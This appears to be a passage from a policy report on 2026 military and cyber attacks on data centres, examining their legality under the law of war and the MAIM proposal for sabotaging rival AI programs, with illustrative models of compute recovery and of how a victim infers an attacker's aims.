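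The Yandex outages also affected glucose monitors, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026), a report by the digital economy research group DIESL. If an attacker could foresee that a diabetic would miss a dangerous reading, any resulting injury would belong in the assessment, while an hour without taxis would not. Moffet and Travers also point to software for water supplies and desalination, and suggest that some attacks could violate the separate ban on destroying what civilians need to survive.

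Such harm is hard to foresee because attackers rarely know which services a data center hosts. That weakens the rule, since attackers are responsible only for effects they could foresee. But it would be strange if a government could claim that it knew about one military customer in a building and not about the hospitals that relied on it. After the attacks of 2026, no government could plausibly deny knowing that bombing a large cloud site might disrupt essential services. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) counts pollution as a further danger to people living nearby, though one that researchers know little about.

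Whether data is an object under the law of war is also in dispute. If it is, permanently destroying civilian files is damage to civilian property, and the files that Amazon and Yandex customers lost would themselves count. Otherwise, the loss of a hospital's records would matter only through the destroyed hardware or any later harm to patients. UNIDIR points out that treating data as an object might also make military data a lawful target in its own right.

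### Why retaliation in kind is not enough

Article 52 prohibits reprisals against civilian objects. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop its own violations. Because Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Protocol, Russian attacks on civilian data centers in Kyiv could not make a civilian data center in Russia a lawful target. The Yandex strikes would have to be justified by what each building was doing or was going to do.

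States outside the Protocol may have only slightly more freedom to carry out reprisals. Under the customary conditions Schmitt lists, the victim state must demand that the violations stop, exhaust other means and give a warning, and a very senior official must authorize a proportionate response. Only the victim may retaliate, and only against the state responsible. Iran therefore could not lawfully bomb a civilian data center in the UAE as a reprisal for a US violation.

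In July 2026, President Trump threatened to destroy one Iranian bridge or power plant each time Iran fired on a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Schmitt thought such strikes would be unlawful unless each target was already a military objective. The United States was not the victim of the attacks on shipping, and it had not met the other conditions for a lawful reprisal.

### What lawyers said about the 2026 strikes

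Moffet and Travers called Iran's March attacks on Amazon data centers likely war crimes. They found no public evidence that the sites were doing military work, and doubted that an attack would have been lawful even if the sites had been. They thought there was too little information to judge the American and Israeli strikes on data centers in Tehran.

Klonowska and Schmitt were more cautious. They considered the attack on the Amazon sites unlawful if the sites were not serving armed forces and were not almost certain to do so later, but they did not know whether the sites were serving armed forces. The Pentagon generally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, which makes sensitive American work in the Gulf less likely, but armed forces often want computing power close to the fighting to reduce delays. Iran's stated aim of identifying the sites'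 role could not justify an attack, because an attacker has to establish that a target is military before striking it.

According to Lawfare, Iran also argued that the US military had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. That would be a much better legal argument if Iran had evidence for it. Buzatu (2026) likewise accepts in *Bombing Clouds* that commercial data centers supporting military AI may sometimes be military objectives. The digital rights group SMEX says data centers should not be lawful targets at all, but this is better understood as a proposal than as a statement of current law, since the Protocol gives extra protection to dams and nuclear power stations but does not mention data centers.

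In *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, Milanovic and Schmitt (2026) examined both sides' justifications in the war between Russia and Ukraine. According to a partisan Russian outlet's summary, *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России* (Коледа, 2026), they said that the strikes on Russian data centers may have been unlawful because Ukraine had offered no evidence of military use. The summary covers only Ukraine's conduct, but the point about evidence is consistent with Zelensky's public explanation of the strikes as retaliation.

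A building in Kyiv that carried Ukrainian military communications could meet the first requirement. But Russia's public claims are too vague to show that each of its targets met it, or that its commanders weighed the civilian harm.

### Lawful, and still an attack on society

The law of war is closer to the tests of function and effect than to the test of intent. Whether a data center is a military objective depends mostly on what it does, and the proportionality rule covers some of the harm that destroying it would cause. A state could therefore lawfully destroy a data center that was guiding missiles, even if millions of people then couldn't use their bank cards for a week. Nuclear strategists would call that strike counterforce by function and largely countervalue by effect.

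Intent still matters in some cases. Mark Lattimer, who heads the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, explains in his Lieber Institute article that an attack with a military purpose can also be a crime against civilians. The International Criminal Court has held that attacking civilians need not be the main aim, and that the presence of a legitimate military target does not rule out the crime. Judges can infer intent from a pattern of attacks. A commander who hit one mixed-use data center might plausibly say that the military servers were the only target, but that claim would be harder to make after destroying every large data center in the country.

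The evidence that could make a strike lawful will probably be secret. The victim's government may not have it and may have to decide how to respond long before any court could examine the attack.

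## Can a strike stop a rival's AI program without becoming an attack on its society?

Every attack on a data center described so far took place during a war. In March 2025, before any of them, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and then Scale AI chief executive Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that considers attacks in peacetime. They predicted that governments would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, and argued that a well-managed threat of sabotage could discourage such bids. They called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

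In nuclear terms, MAIM threatens a preventive counterforce strike. The attacker would want to disable a rival's AI program without harming the rest of the country. Whether that is possible depends on how much compute the attacker would have to destroy and who else was using it.

### Why a bid for dominance would invite sabotage

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that if only one country had it, that country could invent weapons faster than other countries could respond, and might even neutralize their nuclear forces. Rivals couldn't rely on that country's promise of restraint, because nobody would be strong enough to enforce it.

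Hendrycks and Khoja worry about "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. Such a recursion could turn a lead of months into one that no rival could close. It could also produce a system that its developers couldn't control, which would alarm their allies as well as their enemies. A government that saw a recursion starting elsewhere would therefore have a strong motive to interrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja think the government would also have the means, because frontier AI relies on huge, conspicuous data centers and most companies' security is lax.

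RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that other states could consider it an act of war. But even a government acting in self-defense would have to show that each building it hit was a military objective.

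The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, which made a first strike futile. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts this logic by making the first strike a standing policy. Wildeford and Delaney (2025) add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, and that the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Sabotage of an AI project may have none of these features.

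Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are requirements for retaliation, which MAIM doesn't need. A project disabled by sabotage stays disabled even if nobody finds out who did it. That reply is fair, since Schelling's brute force also works without the victim's understanding, but it makes MAIM depend heavily on whether sabotage would disable the project.

### From espionage to attacks on data centers

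*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible responses as a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, which reveals what a rival is building and damages nothing. The next is covert sabotage, which slows or spoils the work without the attacker admitting to it. Overt cyberattacks are a step higher and disrupt the work in a way the victim can't miss. Physical attacks on data centers come after that, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the proposal treats them as a last resort. A government at that stage might hit one site and wait for the rival to respond, or hit many at once. A wider conflict, in which AI projects are no longer the only targets, lies beyond that.

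The escalation ladder is meant to give both sides time. A state can show growing alarm through minor sabotage before doing anything worse, and its rival can slow down or accept inspections. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a rival that ignored these warnings and fortified its data centers would confirm its hostile intentions.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also wanted to limit harm to civilians. They recommended putting large AI data centers in remote areas, as a form of city avoidance. They hoped better monitoring would help states distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones, and so reduce the risk of "maiming datacenters that merely run consumer-facing AI services."

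Sparing consumer data centers could leave a rival able to resume its dangerous AI project. These data centers may play no part in the project on the day of the attack, but many contain the same kinds of chips, and the rival's government could put those chips to work on it the following week.

### How much delay would destroying compute buy?

An AI program could recover from a strike quickly because so many new chips are being made. Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Josh You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

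Suppose a strike destroyed 90 percent of a country's AI compute, but new chips kept arriving on the trend of 3.3-fold annual growth. The country would regain its old total in about six and a half months, or about eight and a half on a 2.5-fold trend. A year after the strike, on the faster trend, it would have nearly three-quarters of the compute it would have had without the strike.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage in compute equals a lead of one to two years. By that rule, a strike that cut a program to a tenth of its compute and kept it there would leave it one to two years behind, a much smaller setback than the damage would suggest on the first day. To stop the program from recovering, the attacker would have to keep destroying new compute or cut off the supply of chips.

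A published model estimates how much physical strikes on American and Chinese compute would delay each country in reaching superintelligence. It assumes that a country gets there at a set level of "effective compute," or physical compute adjusted for improvements in software. The model projects each country's chips and software, removes some of the compute at a chosen date, and calculates how much later the country reaches that level. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's AI compute. Its share falls to 9 percent by the date of the strike, on the assumption that it will become harder for China to import, smuggle or remotely use foreign chips.

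A single attack on existing data centers had very little effect in the model, even when it destroyed 90 percent of a country's compute. Halting chip production caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attacker did it before the country had installed most of the chips it needed. Doing both didn't lengthen the peak delay much, but the combined attack remained effective until later in the race.

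The longest delays came from an indefinite campaign, which destroyed 90 percent of a country's compute at the start and then 90 percent of whatever it added each month. But no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The overall estimate was a delay of roughly one to five years, and the longer delays required strikes on several dozen sites.

These results assume that the defending country would spend whatever it took to keep to its building plans. The author acknowledges that an attack would probably scare off private investors, as happened with some in the Gulf in 2026, so the real delay could be longer unless the government replaced their money. The model also assumes that AI increasingly speeds up AI research, so that software keeps improving quickly on the surviving chips. If progress depended more on a few enormous training runs, losing the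 largest sites would matter more.

Even a short delay may help the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off a dangerous project for some years, until states can agree on a verifiable regime. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counts a six-month delay as success. By that standard, a single large strike might succeed, but it would not permanently disarm the rival.

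### Commercial data centers as a reserve

The estimates so far treat a country's compute as a single stock. But a limited strike would hit the leading developer's data centers and leave the rest, which the government could then requisition.

Suppose a country has 100 units of AI compute and its leading developer uses 20, a number invented for illustration. After the attack, the government gives the developer 90 percent of the surviving compute, the share used in the model.

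| Units destroyed | Of which other users' | Units surviving | Units the developer has after the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 72 |
| 78 | 58 | 22 | 20 |
| 89 | 69 | 11 | 10 |

If the developer took over everyone else's AI compute, an attacker that destroyed only the developer's original data centers could leave it with more than three times the compute it had before the takeover. The attacker would also have to destroy more than 70 percent of the seized compute to return the developer to its original total, and about 86 percent to cut it to half that total.

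A 90 percent takeover is probably optimistic, because chips spread across many sites may be hard to use for one large training run and owners would go to court. But in this example the government would need only a quarter of the surviving compute to restore what the developer had lost. In the published model, the takeover nearly canceled the effect of the combined attack on data centers and chip production. An attack on chip production alone could leave the leading developer with more compute than it would have had without an attack.

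Customers would bear much of the burden of that recovery. Under the model's assumptions, the developer had been using 37 percent of its best compute to serve customers and would use all of it for research after the takeover. Even if an attacker spared every consumer data center, the public could still lose most of its AI services because its own government had taken the chips.

This would be less serious than losing the banks. Payment systems mostly run on ordinary processors, which a government would have little reason to requisition for AI training. An attacker that hit only buildings full of AI chips might leave most payments, hospital records and public services running. But some large sites do both AI work and ordinary computing, as two of the three Yandex data centers did.

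An attacker could also see damage beyond a rival's AI program as an advantage. Clancy and Naugle point out that AI agents serve industry as well as armed forces, so some operations against compute may aim to weaken the rival's economy or a particular sector, such as materials or biochemistry.

### The United States and China would not face the same problem

In November 2026, Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger had computing power equal to about 81,000 H100 chips, and Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

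The gap probably won't close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each chip is less powerful.

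China would struggle to replace lost chips, while the United States could probably replace them faster. China would also have to destroy far more compute than the United States would to have the same proportional effect. The published model's author thinks an American strike would be enormously difficult and a Chinese one almost infeasible. Attacking chip production would also damage China's own program, which relies heavily on imported chips.

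The country with the most reason to fear being left behind is therefore the least able to prevent it. The United States is better able to attack but has less reason to while it stays ahead. China could respond to its weakness by relying on cheaper sabotage or seeking an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a weaker AI power, such as Russia, could prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' projects.

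China's smaller sites don't make a limited American strike easy either. Horinger is one of the country's largest AI data centers, but by August it had received only about 11 percent of the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March. The 910C is China's main domestic AI chip, so an attacker would have to strike well beyond Horinger to stop a national program. Cottier and Bye also think Horinger probably serves a diverse set of users.

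Either country might be more willing to attack if it were already at war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting over Taiwan.

### Could a government recognize the project it needed to stop?

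Sparing civilian data centers requires good intelligence about which ones are civilian. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines the United States discovering that China is stockpiling advanced chips. It concludes that China is trying to build superintelligence and begins sabotage, but China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States would have attacked civilian infrastructure by mistake, and China would have good reason to think the attack was deliberate.

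A government could just as easily miss a rival's breakthrough, because it can learn little about better algorithms from chips and buildings. In early 2025, American policymakers said they were surprised at how good a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had built with modest resources. Arnold worries that fear of missing such a breakthrough could push each side to attack first, especially if it thought the other was about to attack. He doubts that either government could tell a consumer data center from a dangerous one accurately and in time.

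In Epoch's study of the Horinger campus, Cottier and Bye judged that one of the three zones probably contained no powerful AI chips, because its buildings were nearly identical to the others but had far less cooling equipment. That would help an attacker spare some ordinary computing. But their estimate of the computing capacity in the AI buildings had a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and it did not establish what the chips were doing. Intelligence agencies may do better than outside researchers because they can recruit insiders and intercept messages, at least until the developer tightens its security.

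Rehman and his co-authors at RAND expected poor intelligence to make MAIM dangerous. As Mazarr restates their argument, AI progress has no obvious threshold at which to attack, so each side would watch the other with near paranoia, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." They also doubted that the threat was credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The published model's figure is much lower, at several dozen sites, but some of those sites contain several buildings that an attacker would have to destroy separately.

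Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line and expect it to take months or years to lead to superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis thinks that process might take only days or weeks, and he doubts that MAIM would be effective or stable. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that deterrence can work without precise red lines. The United States has never specified exactly how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken the grid down.

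Ambiguity is more useful for deterrence than for choosing targets. A vague threat may make a developer more cautious, but a government that decides to carry it out needs to know which building to hit, and autonomous research may look much like ordinary inference from outside.

The RAND critics also argued that MAIM might fail to deter even if rivals believed the threat. A country that halts its AI program to avoid sabotage loses the program, and would lose little more by continuing and being sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because a determined rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous kinds of research. This is plausible, but that rival would still be building, in better-protected sites that later strikes would have more trouble disabling.

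Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 25 percent that all three happen. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, and he notes that the steps influence one another. He also observes that AI infrastructure is so tied to the economy and the armed forces that the victim may see an attack as more escalatory than the attacker intended.

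### Would sabotage by cyber means be narrower?

A cyberattack could in principle stop one training run without affecting the other workloads in the building, which no missile can do. It would probably kill nobody, and the developer could repair much of the damage. Governments are also used to cyberattacks, whereas a physical attack on another great power's civilian AI project would be far outside current norms, as Delaney notes. Even a suspicion of tampering could help the attacker, since a government that didn't trust its own model might delay its military use, and most of the harm would then fall on the armed forces.

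However, cyberattacks can spread beyond their intended targets. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010, spread to many other computers but did little harm there because its makers had designed it for one kind of equipment. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukrainian organizations with the NotPetya malware, which also crippled companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. Cloud providers share software across many sites, so a mistake in an attack on one site could affect customers everywhere, as some of Amazon's own software faults have.

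A cyberattack might be the most limited kind of strike, but if it went wrong, it might have wider effects than most other strikes. The effects would be narrowest against an isolated training system that serves no customers, but such a system is also the hardest to reach.

Cyberattacks may also become less effective with use, because the developer would investigate each one, fix the weakness that allowed it, and perhaps disconnect its most important systems from outside networks. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. This is one reason Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Companies with valuable secrets are unlikely to welcome that advice, because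 they also need to protect themselves from thieves.

### A small strike may fail, and a large one may not stay limited

An attacker may be unable to disarm a rival's AI program without also harming its society, because the rival can use surviving commercial compute to replace what was destroyed. To prevent this, the attacker has to destroy much of the commercial compute too, and keep destroying its replacements. In the example with 100 units, a strike that hit only the developer did no lasting damage to the AI program, and one that halved the developer's compute destroyed 69 units belonging to other people.

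Cold War planners faced a similar trade-off when they chose between airbursts and ground bursts against missile silos. But unlike an apartment block, which couldn't replace a silo, a commercial data center can replace a military or strategic one. The attacker therefore has a military reason to destroy buildings it would otherwise have spared. As the campaign goes on, attacks on the program become harder to distinguish from attacks on the society, even if the attacker sincerely wants to keep them separate.

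Ukraine's attacks on Yandex roughly illustrate the difficulty, although Ukraine's stated aim was retaliation. The attacks disrupted everyday services across Russia, but Yandex soon moved its AI supercomputers to a new site.

The dilemma is less severe in some cases. A small strike might stop a country's AI program if nearly all its AI chips were in a few isolated training sites, and it had little commercial compute to requisition and no quick way to buy more. Few countries with a frontier program fit this description, since commercial customers help pay for the chips. The dilemma would also be less severe if the attacker needed to delay the program by only a few months, for example to finish negotiations already under way.

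Some of RAND's critics would rather make such strikes pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while protecting and dispersing their data centers in case the promises fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for an AI ecosystem resilient enough to keep working through an attack. A rival that expected a strike to cause little delay would have less reason to attack. But if it attacked anyway, it would have to hit more places, and more of them would probably serve civilians.

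An attacker could also use a small strike to show what it might do next, without trying to disarm its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja see early sabotage partly as a message that the developer has crossed a line. That would be coercion in Schelling's sense, so it would work only if the victim believed that complying would keep the rest of its data centers safe.

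## What does an attack on a mixed target tell the victim about the attacker's aims?

A government that has just lost a large data center can see the damage but has to guess why the attacker struck. If the attacker wanted only to stop an AI program, the danger may already be over. If it wanted to frighten the public into giving in, more attacks are probably coming. In Schelling's tacit bargaining, an attacker conveys its aims through its choice of targets, but this works only if the enemy can see clearly what that choice was.

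### Why limits have to be conspicuous

Enemies at war can rarely negotiate a detailed code of conduct. In a chapter of *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes at length, Schelling explains how they can still settle on limits. In this kind of bargaining, which leaves "little room for fine print," each side shows the limits it is offering through the pattern of its actions, and the other side has to recognize the pattern and reciprocate.

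His main example is the Korean War. American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu River into China, and the United States did not use nuclear weapons. Its enemies left alone the American bases in Japan and the vital area around Pusan, in South Korea. Both sides fought as hard as they could within those limits.

A river is hard to mistake for anything else, which helped that limit hold. Schelling made the same point about poison gas in the Second World War. "No gas" was the one rule that each side could expect the other to think of. Many partial rules were possible, such as using gas only against soldiers or only in defense, and some might have been more sensible than a complete ban. But once a rule permits some use, the case for attacking the next target always seems almost as strong as the case for the last one.

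A line like that is hard to find for data centers. "No attacks on data centers" would be simple, but three countries attacked data centers in 2026. "Only data centers that do important military work" is more like "some gas," because someone has to decide how much work is important and then measure it. Even if an attacker kept to this rule, the victim might not be able to tell, because its government may not know what each customer was running.

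*War's Logic* (2021) points out a weakness in Schelling's account: one side can break a tacit agreement without warning, or the agreement may never have existed. A government soon learns whether its enemy is observing a limit such as a river, but it might never learn whether the enemy had been trying to spare civilian computing.

Schelling also described how an attacker might make a limited aim visible. In his example, Soviet troops enter Iran with support from aircraft based north of the Caucasus, and the United States hits those airfields with small nuclear warheads, far from any city and exploded high enough to avoid fallout. He thought this might show Moscow that Washington was only extending a local war, though he called it risky. Moscow might not have drawn that conclusion, but Soviet officers could at least have observed the location, the size of the blast and the absence of fallout.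 The victim of an attack on a data center could not tell from the damage which work the attacker wanted to stop.

Some critics doubt that bombing communicates well even when the targets are unambiguous. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) argued that a bombing campaign reaches many groups with different interests and may strengthen the hard-liners it was meant to discourage. The attackers may not even intend to send a message, since few military officers think of killing and dying as a form of communication, according to *Coercion Theory* (2020).

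The Tonkin Gulf incident of August 1964 supports the critics. President Johnson announced air strikes on North Vietnam as a "limited and fitting" reply to an attack on American ships, and nearly every senator on the two relevant committees agreed. Schelling observed that North Vietnam's opinion mattered most. The August 4 attack that prompted the strikes almost certainly never happened, so the North Vietnamese had good reason to find the reply puzzling.

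### An illustrative model of the victim's guess

A small model with invented numbers can show how much a victim learns from the target alone. The attacker is either limited, wanting only to halt an AI program, or coercing, wanting to hurt the society until its government gives way. Before learning what the attacker hit, the victim thinks there is a 70 percent chance the attacker is limited and a 30 percent chance it is coercing.

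A limited attacker would strike a purely military AI lab and a mixed-use campus with probability 0.8 each, and a purely civilian economic target with probability 0.05. A coercing attacker would strike the military lab with probability 0.1, the mixed-use campus with probability 0.7 and the civilian target with probability 0.8. Each attacker's probabilities don't have to add up to one, because an attacker could hit more than one kind of target.

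Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, and here the evidence is a strike on the mixed-use campus. Of 1,000 hypothetical attackers, 700 are limited and 300 are coercing. At these probabilities, 560 of the limited attackers and 210 of the coercing ones would strike the campus. After a strike, the victim should therefore put the probability that it faces a coercing attacker at 210 out of 770, or about 27 percent.

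| Target struck | Limited attackers who would strike it | Coercing attackers who would strike it | Belief that the attacker is coercing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI lab | 560 of 700 | 30 of 300 | 5 percent |
| Mixed-use campus | 560 of 700 | 210 of 300 | 27 percent |
| Civilian economic target | 35 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 87 percent |

The victim now has to choose between a narrow reply, such as hitting one similar site, and broad retaliation against the attacker's economy. Suppose broad retaliation is 4 units better than a narrow reply against a coercing attacker, because it makes the attacker stop. Against an attacker with limited aims, it is 1 unit worse because it widens a war that might have stayed small. If *p* is the probability the victim assigns to the attacker being coercive, broad retaliation gains 4*p* and loses 1 − *p* on average, so it is the better choice when *p* is greater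 than 1/(4 + 1), or 20 percent.

A strike on the lab leaves the victim's belief that the attacker has broad aims well below the threshold for broad retaliation, while a strike on the civilian target puts it far above. A strike on the mixed-use campus also puts it above the threshold, so the victim retaliates broadly, even though 73 percent of the attackers who would strike such a campus have limited aims. On these numbers, broad retaliation is reasonable because the victim loses only a quarter as much by retaliating against an attacker with limited aims as it gains by retaliating against one with broad aims.

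In the model, the victim learns almost nothing about the attacker's aims from a strike on a mixed-use campus, because both types of attacker are about equally likely to choose that target. The victim's suspicion was 30 percent before it knew the target, already above the threshold, and fell only to 27 percent afterward. A limited attacker could have cleared itself of suspicion by hitting the lab instead.

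### When the result changes

The outcome depends heavily on what the victim believed beforehand.

| Belief in a coercing attacker before learning the target | After a strike on the lab | After a strike on the campus | After a strike on the civilian target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 percent | 9 percent | 64 percent |
| 20 percent | 3 percent | 18 percent | 80 percent |
| 30 percent | 5 percent | 27 percent | 87 percent |
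| 50 percent | 11 percent | 47 percent | 94 percent |

In every row, the victim's suspicion after a strike on the campus stays close to where it started. It passes the 20 percent threshold only if it started above about 22 percent, compared with 67 percent for a strike on the lab and 2 percent for one on the civilian target. The same strike on a mixed campus might therefore not lead to broad retaliation between governments on fairly good terms, but probably would between bitter enemies.

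This gives some support to the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a government's readiness to sabotage AI projects should be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads the sabotage. A victim that already expected such attacks would initially be less likely to suspect other motives. But an attacker trying to coerce the victim could then claim that it only meant to sabotage an AI project.

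The payoffs matter as much as the starting belief. If the victim lost 1.5 units or more, instead of 1, by retaliating broadly against a limited attacker, it would do better to hold back after a strike on the campus. If it lost 40, perhaps because the attacker had nuclear weapons and a wider war could kill millions, it would have to be 91 percent sure that the attacker was not limited before broad retaliation made sense. Even a strike on a purely civilian target would not make it that sure. The original result therefore fits a strong country attacked by a weak one better than it fits two nuclear powers.

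### Passing off an attack on society as a limited one

A more cautious victim makes the opposite mistake. Suppose the loss from retaliating against a limited attacker is 2 units, which puts the threshold at 33 percent. The victim then treats every strike on a mixed-use campus as limited and is wrong 27 percent of the time. In those cases, a coercing attacker has cut off payments, hospital systems and public services but faces only the response meant for an attacker who wanted to stop a training run.

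Schelling thought that the side winning on the battlefield might take great care to hit only military targets, but that the losing side would notice how much punishment it could inflict "in the guise of tactical warfare." A victim can therefore learn something about its attacker's aims from how the rest of the war is going for the attacker. The Institute for the Study of War reasoned similarly when it linked Russia's strikes on Kyiv's data centers to the failure of Russian offensives.

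Striking a mixed-use campus hides coercive aims less well as more coercing attackers do it. If every coercing attacker were willing to strike one, the probability the victim assigns to coercion after such a strike would rise from 27 to 35 percent. That is just above the more cautious victim's threshold, so broad retaliation would again be worthwhile. Limited attackers might also adapt by avoiding mixed-use campuses whenever they could. If their probability of striking one fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the probability the victim assigns to coercion would reach 43 percent. A limited attacker with no other way to stop the program would then be more likely to be mistaken for a coercing one.

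### What else could the victim observe?

With the original numbers, the victim's belief that the attacker is coercing is only a little above the 20 percent threshold after a strike on the campus, so modest evidence could bring it below. Any clue more than one and a half times as likely to come from a limited attacker as from a coercing one would be enough. But many of the obvious clues fit both types.

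Low casualties are weak evidence of restraint, because a data center employs few people for its size and an attacker that wants bank cards to stop working gains little by killing technicians. The strikes on Yandex disrupted daily life across Russia, though nobody was reported hurt. Heavy casualties would be more informative, particularly if the attacker chose to strike when the most staff were inside.

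The victim can also learn something about the attacker's aims from the choice of weapon. If an accurate missile destroyed a hall full of AI chips and left the ordinary servers next door running, the victim would have some evidence of a limited aim. A cyberattack that stopped one training run and nothing else would be better evidence. With a less accurate weapon, the victim may not even know which building the attacker meant to hit, as with the drone that came down near Amazon's site in Bahrain.

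A victim can easily misread the timing and scale of an attack. Schelling pointed out that armies usually need surprise and concentration to defeat opposing forces, while an attacker that wants to hurt civilians can often take its time and hold back most of the damage it could do. An attacker with the limited aim of halting an AI program might therefore hit a dozen sites in one night, before the developer could move or protect its chips. An attacker trying to coerce the victim might hit one site a week. A frightened government would probably see the attack on a dozen sites as the start of an all-out war and the single strike as restraint.

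Undamaged sites are ambiguous evidence for the same reason. If a payment center survives, the attacker may never have wanted to hurt civilians, or it may be holding the center hostage, as Schelling described with cities. The attacker may also have been unable to hit it. If a data center survived an Iranian attack, for example, the drones might have failed to get through.

An attacker with limited aims could give advance warning to spare civilians some harm. It would lose relatively little by doing so, because a developer can't quickly move tens of thousands of chips, although it could copy the model and prepare its air defenses. A coercing attacker also has reasons to give warning, because its victim has to know what it wants. The victim may therefore learn more from the content of a warning than from the fact that it was given. A demand to stop one training run would fit a limited aim, unlike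 a demand for territory.

Any attacker can claim that its aims are limited. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, considered communicating one's own intentions the hardest part of deterrence. But Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, used a model of crisis bargaining to show that statements alone can change what an adversary believes, depending on what it believed before. In his model, wars can happen because determined states choose not to explain themselves, even when doing so would have prevented the fighting. Covert sabotage makes such explanations difficult, because a government can hardly explain an attack that it denies carrying out.

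The attacker's next target may be the best evidence of its aims. In the model, if the attacker follows the campus with a purely civilian target, the victim's belief that the attacker is trying to coerce it rises from 27 to 86 percent. The belief falls to 4 percent if the next target is a military lab, and to 25 percent if it is another mixed-use campus. These figures treat each choice as independent, which is a generous assumption because an attacker that knows the victim is watching might choose its second target to mislead.

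The victim can learn from the next target only by absorbing another strike, which political leaders may be unwilling to do. They may also have less time than they would like. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) notes that AI tools can greatly speed up military decisions. She also warns that a punishment delivered too fast to stop makes it harder to assure an adversary that it will be safe if it backs down. The strike could also slow the victim's understanding, since the destroyed data center may have been carrying messages and news its leaders needed.

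### Acton on entangled nuclear command systems

Nuclear specialists have long studied a related problem called entanglement, in which two functions share sites or systems, so that an attack on one also harms or threatens the other. The Atlantic Council (2021) lists Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* among the most important works on it. James Acton, a physicist who co-directs the nuclear policy program at the Carnegie Endowment, has since developed the argument as it applies to systems that support both nuclear and conventional war.

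The United States uses early-warning satellites and radars both to detect a nuclear attack and to help shoot down conventional missiles. An enemy fighting a conventional war therefore has a reason to destroy them, even if it doesn't intend to use nuclear weapons. Acton (2019), in *For Better or For Worse*, calls such strikes "incidental attacks," because the damage to nuclear command is a side effect. He thinks they are becoming more likely, partly because American nuclear command relies on more dual-use equipment and has fewer spares than it did in the Cold War.

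*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes three ways an attack on a mixed target could lead to escalation. One is crisis instability, which arises when a government fears losing its nuclear forces before it can use them. China or Russia might take an American strike on a radar as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces, and respond by dispersing mobile missiles or putting bombers on alert. Washington could mistake those precautions for preparations to attack. In extreme circumstances, Russia might use a few nuclear weapons first, to frighten the United States into stopping.

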